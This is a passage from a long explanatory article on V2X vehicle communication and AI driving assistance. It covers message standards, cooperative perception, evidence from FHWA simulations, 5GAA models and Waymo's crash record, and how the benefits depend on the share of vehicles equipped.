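# Safety of AI driving assistance that relies on vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication

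## How vehicles exchange safety data, and what AI does with it

Vehicle-to-everything (V2X) communication is the exchange of data by radio between a vehicle and other vehicles, roadside equipment, pedestrians or a network. Its main safety use is driving assistance. Software in the receiving car compares the incoming data with the car's own position and speed, then warns the driver or, in some designs, slows the car. Many cars already have cameras, radar or lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) for similar purposes, but those sensors need a line of sight, while a radio signal can often get round a corner.

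Engineers name each form of V2X after what the vehicle connects to. Vehicle-to-vehicle (V2V) links connect cars to each other. Vehicle-to-infrastructure (V2I) links connect them to roadside units, which are fixed V2X radios beside the road, sometimes with cameras or lidar. Vehicle-to-network (V2N) links connect them to a server over the mobile phone network. Sources differ on whether V2X includes links to pedestrians. *Collective Perception Service* (2023), a specification from the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), leaves them out of its definition. *Safer Mobility Through V2X Communication* (Kenney, 2026), a keynote from Toyota's research arm, includes vehicle-to-pedestrian (V2P) links and extends the category to anyone sharing the road outside a motor vehicle, including cyclists and scooter riders.

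### Messages at a blind crossing

Suppose the ego vehicle, meaning the car being studied, is approaching a crossing at 50 km/h (13.9 metres per second), and a lorry standing near the corner hides another car coming from the side. A driver who takes one second to react and then brakes hard (at 7 m/s²) needs about 28 metres to stop. If the other car becomes visible only when the ego vehicle is 20 metres from the crossing, even an alert driver will stop too late.

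Such obstructions are common in real crashes. In *Reducing Fatalities in Road Crashes in Japan, Germany, and USA with V2X-Enhanced-ADAS*, Feifel, Erdem and colleagues examined German crash reconstructions and found that two seconds before impact, something blocked the view of 32% of crossing cars, 34% of crossing pedestrians, 30% of motorcycles and 25% of bicycles. The researchers work for Continental, which supplies driver-assistance systems, but these figures are if anything low, because the data cover only stationary obstructions, not moving traffic.

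If the crossing car has a V2X radio, it broadcasts **status messages** about itself. The European version is the Cooperative Awareness Message (CAM), and the American version is the Basic Safety Message (BSM). According to Kenney, the core contents of the BSM are position and time, speed, heading, acceleration, brake status, vehicle size, recent and predicted path, and flags for unusual events. Under ETSI's *Cooperative Awareness Service* (2026), a vehicle sends one to ten CAMs a second to receivers in direct radio range, which must not forward them.

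Some of this information would be useful even without the lorry. Feifel and colleagues found that in 40% of the crossing crashes that the other vehicle caused, it was moving at under 20 km/h. On-board sensors judge slow crossing vehicles poorly, and carmakers may exclude these vehicles from automatic braking to avoid false alarms. The crossing car's own wheel sensors and pedals register directly when it starts to move. However, a status message describes only its sender, so the system can't reveal a car without a radio, or a pedestrian without a device that broadcasts a similar personal message.

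An **event warning** covers a hazard instead of a road user. Suppose a van has broken down just past the corner. An application in the van, or in a car that has detected it, triggers a Decentralized Environmental Notification Message (DENM) with the hazard's type and position. ETSI allows other stations to forward a DENM across a geographical area, so it can reach drivers far outside the sender's radio range. Later messages update or cancel the warning, and another station can also announce that the hazard is over. The receiving software determines whether the hazard is relevant enough to show to the driver.

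If the crossing has traffic lights, a roadside unit can broadcast **signal-timing messages**, which give each signal's current state, the time left before it changes and the manoeuvres it allows. Vehicles can interpret these only with a map message, which describes the lanes as chains of points for about 200 metres back from the stop line. Each permitted connection between an incoming and an outgoing lane has a signal-group number, which ETSI uses to link the lane to its light. From these messages, software in the ego vehicle can work out whether its own lane will still be green on arrival, but not whether the crossing driver will stop at red.

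If the crossing car has no radio, the lorry itself might help, provided it has sensors and V2X. It can send a **shared-detection message**, which lists the objects its sensors have detected. A roadside unit with a camera can send one too. Europe uses the Collective Perception Message (CPM), and the United States uses the Sensor Data Sharing Message (SDSM). In the CPM, each object comes with at least a detection time and a position, and may also come with its speed, size, class (car, pedestrian, animal) and a confidence value. The sender can also describe its sensors' fields of view and the stretches of road it is observing. ETSI includes these so that a receiver can identify unoccupied road. Without them, an empty list of objects could mean either an empty road or a blocked camera.

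### Direct radio and the mobile network

All these messages can travel by direct V2X, which ETSI defines as local exchange between sender and receiver without base stations or the internet. Two families of radio do this. One adapts Wi-Fi to work without an access point. It is called ITS-G5 in Europe and was called dedicated short-range communication (DSRC) in the United States. The other, cellular V2X (C-V2X), adapts mobile phone protocols and has a direct mode in which devices transmit to each other without a phone mast.

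The message formats do not depend on the radio, as Feifel and colleagues point out, but that is little comfort to a car with the wrong receiver. A Wi-Fi-based unit can't decode a C-V2X transmission. Even the 4G and 5G versions of C-V2X cannot interoperate with each other. Regions have made different choices, and Kenney gives the position in May 2026:

| Region | Direct radio in use | Spectrum | Equipped vehicles |
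|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | Wi-Fi-based (ITS-G5) | 70 MHz in the 5.9 GHz band | more than 2.5 million |
| Japan | Wi-Fi-based | 10 MHz at 760 MHz | more than 700,000 |
| China | 4G-based C-V2X | 20 MHz in the 5.9 GHz band | about 100,000 active |
| United States | 4G-based C-V2X, after a 2024 rule change | 30 MHz in the 5.9 GHz band | very few |

The alternative is to relay data through the mobile network and a cloud service. Range is then no problem, and the car needs only the data connection that many models already have. Delay is harder to limit. For signal-timing messages, ETSI requires a response within 100 milliseconds over direct radio but sets no maximum for the cellular route. A one-second delay makes no difference to a warning about ice two kilometres ahead, but it takes up half the available time when a car will emerge from behind a lorry in two seconds.

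### From sensor to brake

A status message from the crossing car passes through several components before the ego driver gets an alert, and each of them can spoil the message.

A satellite receiver first fixes the crossing car's position, while sensors in the car supply its speed and heading. Tunnels and tall buildings block or reflect satellite signals. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research, discusses this weakness. Retrofitted units may have no connection to the car's internal sensors, in which case they must also derive its motion from the satellite fixes. Any error at this stage goes into the message, and the position looks as reliable to the recipient as any other.

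Software then combines the values and the time of the position fix into a message, adds a digital signature and passes it to the radio. The signature and its certificate let a receiver check that an authorised device sent the message and that nobody altered it on the way, but they don't show that the position is correct.

Buildings and the lorry weaken the radio signal, and transmissions from other radios can collide with it. The sender may also have to transmit less often when the channel is crowded. Status messages are broadcast without confirmation of receipt, so the crossing car cannot detect that the ego vehicle missed one.

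If the message arrives, the ego vehicle's software checks the signature, decodes the contents and projects the crossing car's position forward from the time stamp to the present. It places both cars in the same coordinates, which adds the ego vehicle's position error to the sender's. Then it estimates the risk of a collision and, if the risk is high enough, sounds a warning or sends a request to the brakes. Whether a message should be allowed to trigger braking depends partly on how rigorously the whole chain has been protected against malfunction, which carmakers grade by Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL).

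The standards mostly govern the sender. Kenney notes that the industry standardises the transmission of BSMs but leaves open what a receiving vehicle does with them. Two cars from different makers could receive the same message at the same spot, and both would comply even if one sounded an alarm and the other did nothing. When the output is a warning, the driver has to respond, but may be looking elsewhere or may have stopped paying attention after too many false alarms.

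### Rules and learned systems

The risk estimate in the middle of that chain can be very simple. For each car, divide the distance to the point where the paths cross by the speed:

t = d / v

Say the ego vehicle is 40 metres from the point where its path crosses another car's, travelling at 13.9 m/s, and the other car is 30 metres from it at 10 m/s. They will arrive after 2.9 and 3.0 seconds. The system might warn the driver whenever the arrival times differ by less than one second and the ego vehicle is less than three seconds away. Both conditions hold here, so it warns the driver. The ego vehicle needs 28 metres to stop, which leaves a margin of 12 metres, or slightly under 0.9 seconds, and every delay in the system reduces that margin.

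Such a system is rule-based. Engineers wrote the conditions and chose the thresholds, so anyone with the code can work out exactly when it will warn. It can still be wrong, because a rule may rest on a bad assumption. The rule above assumes constant speed, so it would raise a false alarm for every driver who approaches quickly and then brakes at the stop line. A better rule would also use the brake status in the message or the state of the traffic light.

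Most V2X functions in cars on the road today seem to be of this kind, though outsiders cannot be sure because makers need not disclose what their receivers do. This would make sense, since status messages and event warnings arrive as numbers and codes, with nothing in them for an AI system to recognise.

Learned systems come in where the input is raw sensor data or where the behaviour is hard to write down. They are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour results from training on large numbers of examples. In driving they have roughly the following jobs:

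- **Detection** turns camera pixels or lidar points into a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence.
- **Prediction** estimates where each detected road user will be over the next few seconds.
- **Planning** selects the ego vehicle's own path and speed.

However, a car that uses a simple rule can still depend on a neural network elsewhere. Suppose the ego vehicle applies the simple, transparent arrival-time rule to an object from a shared-detection message. The object is probably in the message because a neural network in the lorry or the roadside unit detected it in an image. If that network mistook a shadow for a pedestrian, the rule will produce a warning about a shadow. The receiver can reduce such errors by ignoring objects with low confidence values in the message, but it will also ignore some real ones.

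### Sharing what the sensors see

Cooperative perception is the detection of objects by combining the ego vehicle's sensor data with data from other vehicles or roadside units. Most of the AI research on V2X safety that later sections draw on concerns this task. The methods differ mainly in how far the sender processes its data before transmission, which largely determines how much it has to transmit.

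In **early fusion**, the sender transmits raw sensor data and the ego vehicle runs its detector on the combined data, so no information is lost in processing beforehand. Two cars may each have too few lidar points to recognise a cyclist, but their combined points may be enough. However, a sweep of 100,000 points at 16 bytes per point is 1.6 megabytes, so ten sweeps a second require 128 megabits per second from a single sender. A typical Wi-Fi-based V2X channel carries about 6 megabits per second, shared by all senders in range.

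In **late fusion**, the opposite extreme, the sender runs its own detector and transmits only the resulting list of objects, which is what a shared-detection message contains. Twenty objects at perhaps 40 bytes each take up 800 bytes, about one two-thousandth the size of the raw sweep. However, the ego vehicle has no access to anything the sender's detector discarded, so if neither car's detector was confident about the cyclist, the merged list will not include the cyclist.

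**Intermediate fusion** sends features, the values a neural network computes partway between raw points and finished boxes. They usually form a grid over the ground, with a set of values in each cell describing what the network has found there. Sending features takes less bandwidth than sending raw points only if the features are compressed. An uncompressed grid of 200 by 200 cells with 64 four-byte values per cell is about 10 megabytes, several times larger than the raw sweep it came from. These methods therefore shrink the values or send only the cells that seem to matter. Sending 1% of the cells would take about 100 kilobytes per sweep. Unlike finished detections, features can be used only by a network trained to read them, so two carmakers would have to agree on much more than a message format.

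All three approaches require the ego vehicle to align the sender's data with its own in space and time. Zhang and colleagues describe how differences in position, time stamp and point density complicate this for lidar. An error in the sender's estimate of its own position or orientation is called a pose error. If the sender's heading estimate is off by one degree, an object 50 metres from it appears almost 0.9 metres out of place.

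Researchers usually score cooperative perception by **average precision (AP)**. A detected box counts as correct if its overlap with a real object's box exceeds a set share, often 50% or 70%, of the total area the two boxes cover. The evaluator ranks all detections by confidence and, at each step down the list, calculates the share of real objects found so far (recall) and the share of detections so far that were correct (precision). AP is the average precision over all levels of recall, counting precision as zero at any level the detector never reaches.

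For example, suppose a scene contains four real cars and a detector reports five. Ranked by confidence, its first, second and fourth detections are correct. Precision is 1 when it finds the first car, 1 at the second and 0.75 at the third. It misses the fourth car, which counts as 0, so AP is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average of AP over several object classes. AP is useful because both missed cars and false detections lower it. But it gives a parked car 80 metres away the same weight as one about to come out from behind a lorry, so a higher AP does not necessarily make a crash less likely.

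Driver assistance warns or briefly intervenes while a human drives and remains responsible for watching the road, whereas an automated driving system performs the whole driving task itself, at least under certain conditions. Much of the research evidence on cooperative perception comes from automated driving. *Perception Sharing for Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Using Sensor Data Sharing Messages*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes a demonstration in which delivery vehicles hid a pedestrian from an automated car that was about to turn left, and a lidar unit broadcast the pedestrian's position as an SDSM. A human driver would have needed a warning based on that message, early enough to notice it, understand it and brake.

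## Three views on how far a car should rely on received data

The time such a warning gives depends on the car's speed and its distance from the hazard. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian steps into its lane from behind a parked van. If the van hides the pedestrian until the car is 15 metres away, the driver and the on-board sensors have 1.1 seconds before the car reaches the pedestrian. If a roadside unit reports the pedestrian when the car is 40 metres away, they have 2.9 seconds.

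Whether the extra 1.8 seconds prevents a collision depends on who or what responds. The outcomes below assume a dry road, hard braking at 7 m/s² and a pedestrian who is still in the lane when the car arrives. They also allow 0.3 seconds for the on-board system to react or for the message to arrive, the figure used for both delays in 5GAA's *Study on Dynamic V2X Use Cases* (2026). 5GAA is an industry association that promotes cellular V2X.

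| First information | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Driver sees the pedestrian at 15 m | Driver brakes after 1 s | Collision at 48 km/h |
| On-board sensors detect the pedestrian at 15 m | Car brakes by itself | Collision at 23 km/h |
| Message at 40 m | Driver brakes 1 s after the warning | Car stops 8 m short |
| Message at 40 m | Driver brakes 2.5 s after the warning | Collision at 48 km/h |
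| Message at 40 m, then on-board sensors at 15 m | Car slows gently (2 m/s²), then brakes hard | Car stops 4 m short |
| On-board sensors at 15 m, but the car passes the van at 40 km/h | Car brakes by itself | Car stops 3 m short |

A driver who is slow to respond to the message does no better than one who never got it. Automatic braking without any message removes more than three-quarters of the impact energy, and a car that slows down for the van needs no message at all. So the same example can support three different positions:

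- The **shared-sensing view** is that cars need data from other vehicles and the roadside, because no on-board sensor can detect what an obstacle hides.
- The **confirmation view** is that received data should warn the driver or prepare the car, but that the car's own sensors should confirm the danger before it brakes hard.
- The **self-sufficiency view** is that a car must be safe with no messages at all, so engineers should put their effort into on-board sensing.

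These are not quite rival camps. 5GAA, for one, argues for shared sensing and for confirmation in the same report.

### Shared sensing as a necessity

A better camera cannot see past the parked van. Zhang and colleagues point out that obstructions leave even a car with high-resolution cameras, radar and lidar less time to anticipate hazards. The research report *Development of a Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* states that on-board sensors alone may detect hidden pedestrians too late, "leaving insufficient time for safe braking or maneuvering".

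American public bodies have made the same case to the US Department of Transportation. The state highway officials' association called communication "essential for extending the range of vehicle-based sensing", according to AASHTO Journal's *AASHTO Files Comments to USDOT Regarding V2X Communications*. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, described V2X as "life-saving technology" and asked for "rapid action", citing more than 40,000 road deaths a year. But that total includes many crashes in which nothing blocked anyone's view, so it doesn't show how many lives V2X would save.

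The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has gone further and built a system. A camera or lidar at a junction detects a pedestrian, and a roadside unit broadcasts the detection in a shared-detection message about ten times a second. An automated car receives the message, matches each reported object with its own detections, and continuously estimates the object's position and motion. If the estimate indicates that the object is about to cross the car's planned path, the car replans to give way.

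In August 2025, FHWA demonstrated this with real vehicles at the ITS World Congress in Atlanta and offered rides to more than 500 visitors. A camera detected a pedestrian crossing in front of an emergency vehicle, and an automated car approaching from behind gave way smoothly even though it had no line of sight to the pedestrian. The demonstration is good evidence that the whole system can work outside a simulator, but it can't be used to estimate how often the system would fail, because everyone involved knew where and when the pedestrian would cross.

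FHWA reports a more striking result from simulation, a fall of up to 98% in pedestrian collisions "for the specific test scenarios". FHWA's *Enhancing Vulnerable Road User Safety at Signalized Intersections Through Cooperative Perception* (2024) gives the same figure from the same simulator and includes enough detail to judge it.

In these tests, three stopped lorries or buses hid a pedestrian from an automated car. The car was either turning left, at a target speed of 4 or 5 m/s, or going straight on, at 8.9 or 13.4 m/s. The researchers also varied the pedestrian's speed and the gap the car had to leave when giving way. They ran each of the 16 combinations three times with sharing and three times without. All 48 runs without sharing ended in a collision, compared with one of the 48 runs with sharing.

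Another five runs with sharing were near misses, in which the car came within 1.5 seconds of a collision. All six bad runs were among the 24 in which the car went straight on, so a quarter of the runs at those higher speeds ended in a collision or a near miss despite the messages.

The 100% collision rate without sharing resulted largely from the test design. FHWA chose starting conditions so that at least three-quarters of those runs would end in a collision or near miss. This is a sensible way to test whether sharing can help a car avoid a likely collision, but it doesn't measure how many real crashes sharing would prevent.

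The car without messages was also a weak baseline. It was designed to slow down only when it detected a pedestrian, so it drove past the lorries without slowing for anyone they might hide. In the left turns it hit the pedestrian even at a target speed of 4 m/s, from which braking at the simulator's limit of 8 m/s² stops a car in one metre. Either the pedestrian appeared almost at the bumper or the software was slow to react. A more cautious car might have avoided many of these collisions without receiving any messages.

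Test conditions were favourable in other ways too. The radio link had no delay and lost no messages, and the simulated roadside sensor was never more than about 14 centimetres out. The heading of USDOT's summary of the work, *A Simulation Study on Cooperative Perception for Vulnerable Road Users* (2025), rightly includes the phrase "under ideal conditions". FHWA also discarded and repeated eight runs because of faults in the simulation setup or the driving software, some of which made the car leave the road or fail to move. The agency lists delay, packet loss and sensor error as subjects for future tests.

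The one collision with sharing is worth following step by step, because the information arrived in time and the car still hit the pedestrian. The car had known the pedestrian's position for a long while, but it could not predict a conflict until the pedestrian began to walk, 3.6 seconds before the impact. From there the time went as follows:

1. The pedestrian took 0.7 seconds to reach walking speed.
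2. The collision check assumed that the car was already moving at its commanded speed, which it was not, and so missed the conflict for 0.6 seconds.
3. The software had too few points on the road to plan a path for 0.4 seconds.
4. It ordered a stop, but 0.4 seconds of that had little effect on the car's speed.
5. A message then arrived without the pedestrian in it. The software deleted the track and needed 0.3 seconds to confirm a new one.

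By then the car was 10 metres away and travelling at 9.6 m/s. It braked but still hit the pedestrian at 4 m/s. Only the last of these delays involved the message, and better software would have tolerated one missing detection. Still, the average run lost track of the moving pedestrian for between 20% and 50% of the time, even with a perfect radio link. Sharing data shifts the difficulty from detecting the pedestrian to using the detection well, which also seems to be hard.

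5GAA calculates when a message must arrive to be useful. The association has over 100 members, including carmakers, parts suppliers, mobile operators and chip companies, and many of them stand to gain from V2X sales. Its report relies on models and on measurements of delay and positioning, not on crash data.

One of its models concerns a cyclist who runs a red light at 25 km/h while the ego vehicle approaches on green at 60 km/h, with no line of sight between them. Until the cyclist is 7.1 metres from the junction, the ego vehicle cannot rule out that the cyclist will stop. It then has 0.66 seconds to receive a message before it is too late for its driver to slow down enough. The cyclist's device sends ten messages a second, so the vehicle has six chances to receive one. If the device reports the cyclist two metres behind their true position, the vehicle has only 0.37 seconds and three chances.

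According to 5GAA, at least one of three consecutive messages will get through in all but about one case in 10,000, even in heavy traffic. This is probably too optimistic, because 5GAA multiplies the messages' loss rates as if the losses were independent. A building that blocks one message is likely to block the next one a tenth of a second later.

In another model, the vehicle in front blocks the view of a stationary one, then suddenly changes lane and reveals it. At 80 km/h, a driver who takes 2.4 seconds to react and then brakes firmly (4 m/s²) needs 117 metres to stop, measured from the moment the message is sent. Most drivers leave a much smaller gap, so a message from the stationary vehicle itself would be valuable. For a car at 120 km/h that brakes hard after a one-second reaction, 5GAA gives a stopping distance of only 71.9 metres. This figure leaves out the braking from 120 to 80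 km/h, and the correct distance is about 116 metres. The error does not weaken the argument, since a longer stopping distance makes early information more useful.

5GAA also argues for sharing data because bad weather limits a car's own sensors. Lidar loses more than half its range when fog cuts visibility below 200 metres, and extreme rain can cut radar's range by about 45%. Status messages are not limited in this way, but shared-detection messages may be, since the roadside camera that supplies the detections can be in the same fog as the car.

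### Received data as preparation

A driver or engineer can accept all of this and still not want the car to act on a message alone. 5GAA itself writes that received information can "prepare a vehicle or a driver for a future event", and that V2X supports on-board sensors "without implying the displacement of existing sensor technologies". In three of its four use cases, the driver gets a warning or notice and brakes. In the fourth, the car slows for a traffic light by itself while the driver supervises.

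This position carries some weight because 5GAA's members include carmakers and suppliers, although a joint report does not bind any one company. 5GAA also reports that many of these carmakers would prefer to let the driver decide whether to stop or proceed at a traffic light, even when their system expects the car to run a red. They are unlikely to overrule a driver based on somebody else's camera if they are this reluctant to do so based on their own.

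This caution is reasonable because needless hard braking can cause a rear-end collision, while a needless warning is only annoying. The carmaker can also test and calibrate its own sensors, but it knows little about the condition of a camera on a pole or in another company's lorry.

The traffic-light case best shows what preparation can achieve. Suppose a car travelling at about 15 m/s is 45 metres from the stop line when the light turns yellow, three seconds before red. A car with only its own camera needs 0.3 seconds to detect the change and should then give the driver a second's warning. This leaves 25 metres to stop, so the car must brake at 4.5 m/s², which passengers will find abrupt.

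With signal-timing messages, the car can warn the driver at 75 metres and start to slow at a comfortable 2 m/s² at 60 metres. At about 42 metres, its camera can confirm that the light has changed, and the car keeps slowing. 5GAA acknowledges that the light may instead stay green, because some signals change their timing at short notice when a bus or a pedestrian requests priority. In that case, the car has lost a little speed.

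Confirmation works well here because the camera has a clear view of the light. The car cannot confirm the hidden pedestrian until it is 15 metres away, so under a strict rule that messages may only warn, any response before that point depends on the driver. In the table, a driver who reacts in one second stops with 8 metres to spare, while one who takes 2.5 seconds hits the pedestrian at almost full speed.

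An earlier warning helps drivers who react slowly, but it has a drawback. In 5GAA's pedestrian model, the driver slows comfortably, at 2.9 m/s², so that the pedestrian has left the lane before the car arrives. A driver who reacts in one second needs the alert 45.8 metres ahead. Allowing for a 2.5-second reaction and a two-metre error in the pedestrian's position raises this distance to 81.9 metres.

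The phones that would supply these positions may be off by even more than two metres. In London, 5GAA tested a phone that estimated its own accuracy at 3.8 metres when the user held it, but at up to 15 metres when it was in a back pocket.

From 81.9 metres, the car takes about 6.7 seconds to reach the crossing if the driver slows as the model assumes. The pedestrian may need less than three seconds to cross. Because the system must warn early enough for the slowest driver, a quicker driver could receive an alert, slow down and reach the crossing after the pedestrian has left it. 5GAA concedes that drivers might find such alerts superfluous or irritating, and that their reactions need study.

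The obvious compromise is for the car to slow gently when a message warns of danger and brake hard only after its on-board sensors confirm the danger. 5GAA leaves carmakers to determine how much slowing drivers would accept before confirmation.

### Safe with no messages

Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, comes closest to the self-sufficiency view in practice. In a submission to Australia's National Transport Commission, Waymo (2024) describes a system of software and hardware that, "when integrated into the vehicle, performs all driving functions". In an earlier safety report, Waymo (2020) states that its sensors have a range of up to 300 metres and continuously read the colour of traffic lights, which a signal-timing message would also provide.

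Srikanth Thirumalai, who is in charge of Waymo's on-board software, told a conference in Las Vegas that lidar and radar provide "an additional safety net". Fortune (2025) contrasted this approach with Tesla's pursuit of self-driving cars that rely on cameras alone. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Thirumalai said that safe deployment at scale takes more than better AI. These statements show that Waymo builds its safety margin into the car, but they neither reject V2X nor establish that other companies should do the same.

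There is a strong argument for designing cars that don't depend on received data. On-board sensors can detect a cyclist who has no radio, whereas forecasts of V2X crash benefits depend heavily on how many road users have one. On-board sensors also keep working when roadside equipment fails. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic lights. In a filing with the state regulator, Waymo reported that 829 of its vehicles operated in the area at some point between noon and 11 p.m. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. A car that relied on signal-timing messages would have needed the same fallback, since a traffic light without power has no timing to broadcast. Even with this rule, Waymo called the outage "a novel challenge" for its fleet.

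For hidden pedestrians, the self-sufficient answer is to slow down near anything that could hide one. How much the car must slow down depends on how close the pedestrian might appear. In the earlier example, passing the van at 40 km/h was slow enough for a pedestrian who became visible at 15 metres, but for one who steps out 5 metres ahead, the car would have to pass at about 23 km/h. A robotaxi company can program its cars to do this wherever it judges the risk to be high. In a car with driver assistance, the driver sets the speed, and few drivers would keep to 23 km/h along a whole street of parked vans.

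Waymo's crash record is the best evidence that on-board sensing can do much to make driving safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American car insurers fund, analysed it in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a human driver in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They were involved in 64 crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police. Human drivers in the same places and years would have had about 200 over the same distance, so Waymo's rate per mile was 68% lower.

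The difference was larger for crashes with injuries (81%) and for crashes that involved no other vehicle (85%). The crash rate was 76% lower than for human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small.

The comparison required a lot of judgement, because driverless-car companies must report crashes that most people would never mention to the police. The researchers read the crash descriptions and decided which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Across all companies, 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Any bias in the result may well be against Waymo, because the human figures include only reported crashes and human drivers fail to report around half of theirs.

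Neither IIHS's account nor the abstract of the underlying study mentions V2X. Given how Waymo describes its system, the cars probably achieved this record with little or no help from safety messages, though the study does not establish that. If so, a car without V2X can be much safer than a human driver. The record does not show whether V2X would make the cars safer still, because IIHS had no comparison of the same cars on the same streets with and without messages. Its account also does not separate crashes in which something blocked the view from the rest.

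The study also cannot show that sensors caused the improvement. As IIHS's president notes, human drivers "can be impaired or drowsy or suffer lapses in attention". A computer has none of these problems, whatever sensors it uses, so part of the 68% improvement would probably remain with worse sensors.

Some of the remaining crashes may be an argument for V2X in the other car. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) found that driverless vehicles were unlikely to be the striking vehicle or the main contributor to a crash. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human-driven cars did, but were hit from behind only 40% less often. More lidar on a Waymo car will not do much about an inattentive driver behind it, but a status message from the Waymo car might help if the car behind could receive it and warn its driver in time.

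Teoh and colleagues limit their results to the driverless vehicles they studied, so a carmaker can't put Waymo's sensors in an ordinary car and expect Waymo's crash rate. With driver assistance, a person's reaction time and lapses of attention still matter. IIHS warns that supervising partial automation brings its own risks, because the task is monotonous and many drivers trust the technology too much.

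### Where the views part

All three views allow for good on-board sensors, and all have to accept that obstacles block them. The disagreement is mostly about facts, and it comes down to seven questions:

1. **How many road users need V2X before anyone benefits?** If the answer is most of them, self-sufficiency is the only safe assumption for years to come. Roadside sensors could change this.
2. **What have trials and deployments on real roads shown?** A warning that works in a model is of little use if drivers ignore it or switch it off.
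3. **How often are status messages late, lost or inaccurate?** A window of 0.37 seconds leaves little room for any of these.
4. **Does cooperative perception still work over a real radio link?** FHWA's simulation assumed a perfect one.
5. **When does shared sensing make a car drive worse?** If bad data can cause collisions that the car would have avoided alone, counting the crashes that sharing prevents is not enough.
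6. **Can a car detect false data from an authorised sender?** A valid signature does not make a reported pedestrian real.
7. **May a received message brake the car, and how hard?** The confirmation view depends on this most of all, since a hidden pedestrian may become visible too late for confirmation to help.

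## How many road users must be equipped before anyone benefits

A status message needs a radio at both ends. Its usefulness therefore depends on the equipped share, which is the fraction of road users that carry working, compatible V2X equipment. Call this share p. If chance alone determines which cars have the equipment, two cars that meet at a blind crossing can exchange status messages with probability

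p × p = p²

If 10% of road users are equipped, status messages cover only 1% of encounters, because both road users must have the equipment. Coverage rises to 9% of encounters when 30% are equipped, and reaches half when about 71% are.

Shared-detection messages improve the odds, because any equipped vehicle with a view of the hidden car can report it. Suppose k bystander vehicles have such a view. The ego vehicle still needs a radio, which it has with probability p. It also needs at least one sender among k + 1 vehicles, namely the hidden car and the bystanders. The chance that none of them has a radio is (1 − p)^(k+1), so the ego vehicle learns of the hidden car with probability

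p × (1 − (1 − p)^(k+1))

With three bystanders, this gives 3.4% when 10% of road users are equipped and 22.8% when 30% are. If the pedestrian has no device, only the bystanders can transmit, so the exponent drops to k. At a crossing with a working roadside sensor, the ego vehicle is the only road user that needs a radio.

| Equipped share | Status messages only | Hidden car, three bystanders | Hidden pedestrian, three bystanders | Crossing with roadside sensor |
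|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.04% | 0.03% | 1% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.4% | 2.7% | 10% |
| 30% | 9% | 22.8% | 19.7% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 46.9% | 43.8% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 69.4% | 68.1% | 70% |

No figure in the table exceeds the equipped share, because shared detections can make up for a missing sender but not for a missing receiver. Carmakers hesitate partly because someone who buys the equipment when p is 10% will get status messages from one car in ten. Kenney lists this among the obstacles to deployment: the cost is easy to model, but the benefit to customers depends on other people's decisions, and the first company to market gains no advantage.

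Equipped cars cluster by age, brand and place, so these formulas' assumption that one vehicle's equipment is independent of another's is only approximately true. If 20% of vehicles are equipped on half the roads and none on the other half, the average is still 10%, but status messages cover 2% of encounters instead of 1%, all of them on the first half of the roads. If crashes are more common among older cars without radios, the benefit is smaller than p² implies.

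Bystanders are not independent either. A lorry that hides a car from the ego vehicle probably also hides it from the vehicles queuing behind, and a country road at night may have no bystanders at all. If half of all crossings have six bystanders and half have none, the average is still three, but the 22.8% falls to 18.3%. Besides a radio, a bystander needs sensors and the software to share what they detect.

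Event warnings can help drivers even when so few vehicles have V2X that status messages are almost worthless, because hazards such as breakdowns and ice stay in place. Suppose a van breaks down on a motorway and 300 cars pass it in the next 20 minutes. Even if only 1% of vehicles are equipped, there is a 95% chance that the van or at least one of those cars has V2X. An equipped car that arrives later could then get a warning, provided that the van or an earlier car detected and reported the breakdown and that a roadside unit or cloud service stored the report. Storage is needed because a passing car that sent the report may be far out of radio range by then.

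### A motorway simulation

*Impact of ADAS and V2X Penetration Rates on Cooperative Active Safety*, by Lucas-Estañ, Coll-Perales and colleagues, tested how the share of equipped vehicles affects rear-end collisions. The researchers simulated a five-kilometre motorway with two lanes in each direction and an average speed of 130 km/h. One vehicle braked suddenly at 9 m/s², and they counted the collisions behind it. Vehicles had on-board sensors, V2X, both or neither. The equipment only warned drivers, who then had to brake themselves.

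Collisions fell by half when 66% of vehicles had sensors alone, 55% had V2X alone, or 45% had both. Sensors did better at low shares because they work whether or not the braking car is equipped, so their benefit grows roughly in proportion to the share of vehicles equipped. According to Lucas-Estañ and colleagues, V2X brings a larger benefit than sensors alone only when more than 20% of vehicles are equipped.

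V2X halved the collisions at 55% adoption, even though p² is only 30%, probably because motorway crashes come in chains. When the first car in a line brakes, the third car's sensors can detect only the second car, so the third driver cannot respond until the second driver has. If the second car has no equipment, the third driver starts to brake after about 3.35 seconds. A message directly from the first car cuts this to about 0.8 seconds. Drivers further back also benefit, even without equipment, because the brake lights ahead of them come on sooner.

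The size of these gains depends on the simulation's assumption that an unwarned driver reacts in 2.5 seconds and a warned driver in 0.75 seconds, a difference of 63 metres at 130 km/h. A driver who takes 2.5 seconds even after a warning, as in some of 5GAA's models, would gain nothing from the warning in the simplest case of two cars. The simulation uses 0.75 seconds for warnings from both sensors and V2X, so its comparison of the two is probably more reliable than its estimate of either benefit. However, the simulation leaves out automatic braking, and including it would make the sensors look better. Two of the five researchers work for Toyota's research arm, which develops V2X.

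More vehicles must be equipped before V2X helps at intersections than on motorways. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Avino and colleagues in which collisions at intersections fell by more than 20% only when every vehicle had V2X. On a motorway, any of a long line of cars might send a useful message, but at an intersection the particular car that poses the danger must have a radio, or something nearby must detect and report it.

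### Forecasts of crashes and deaths

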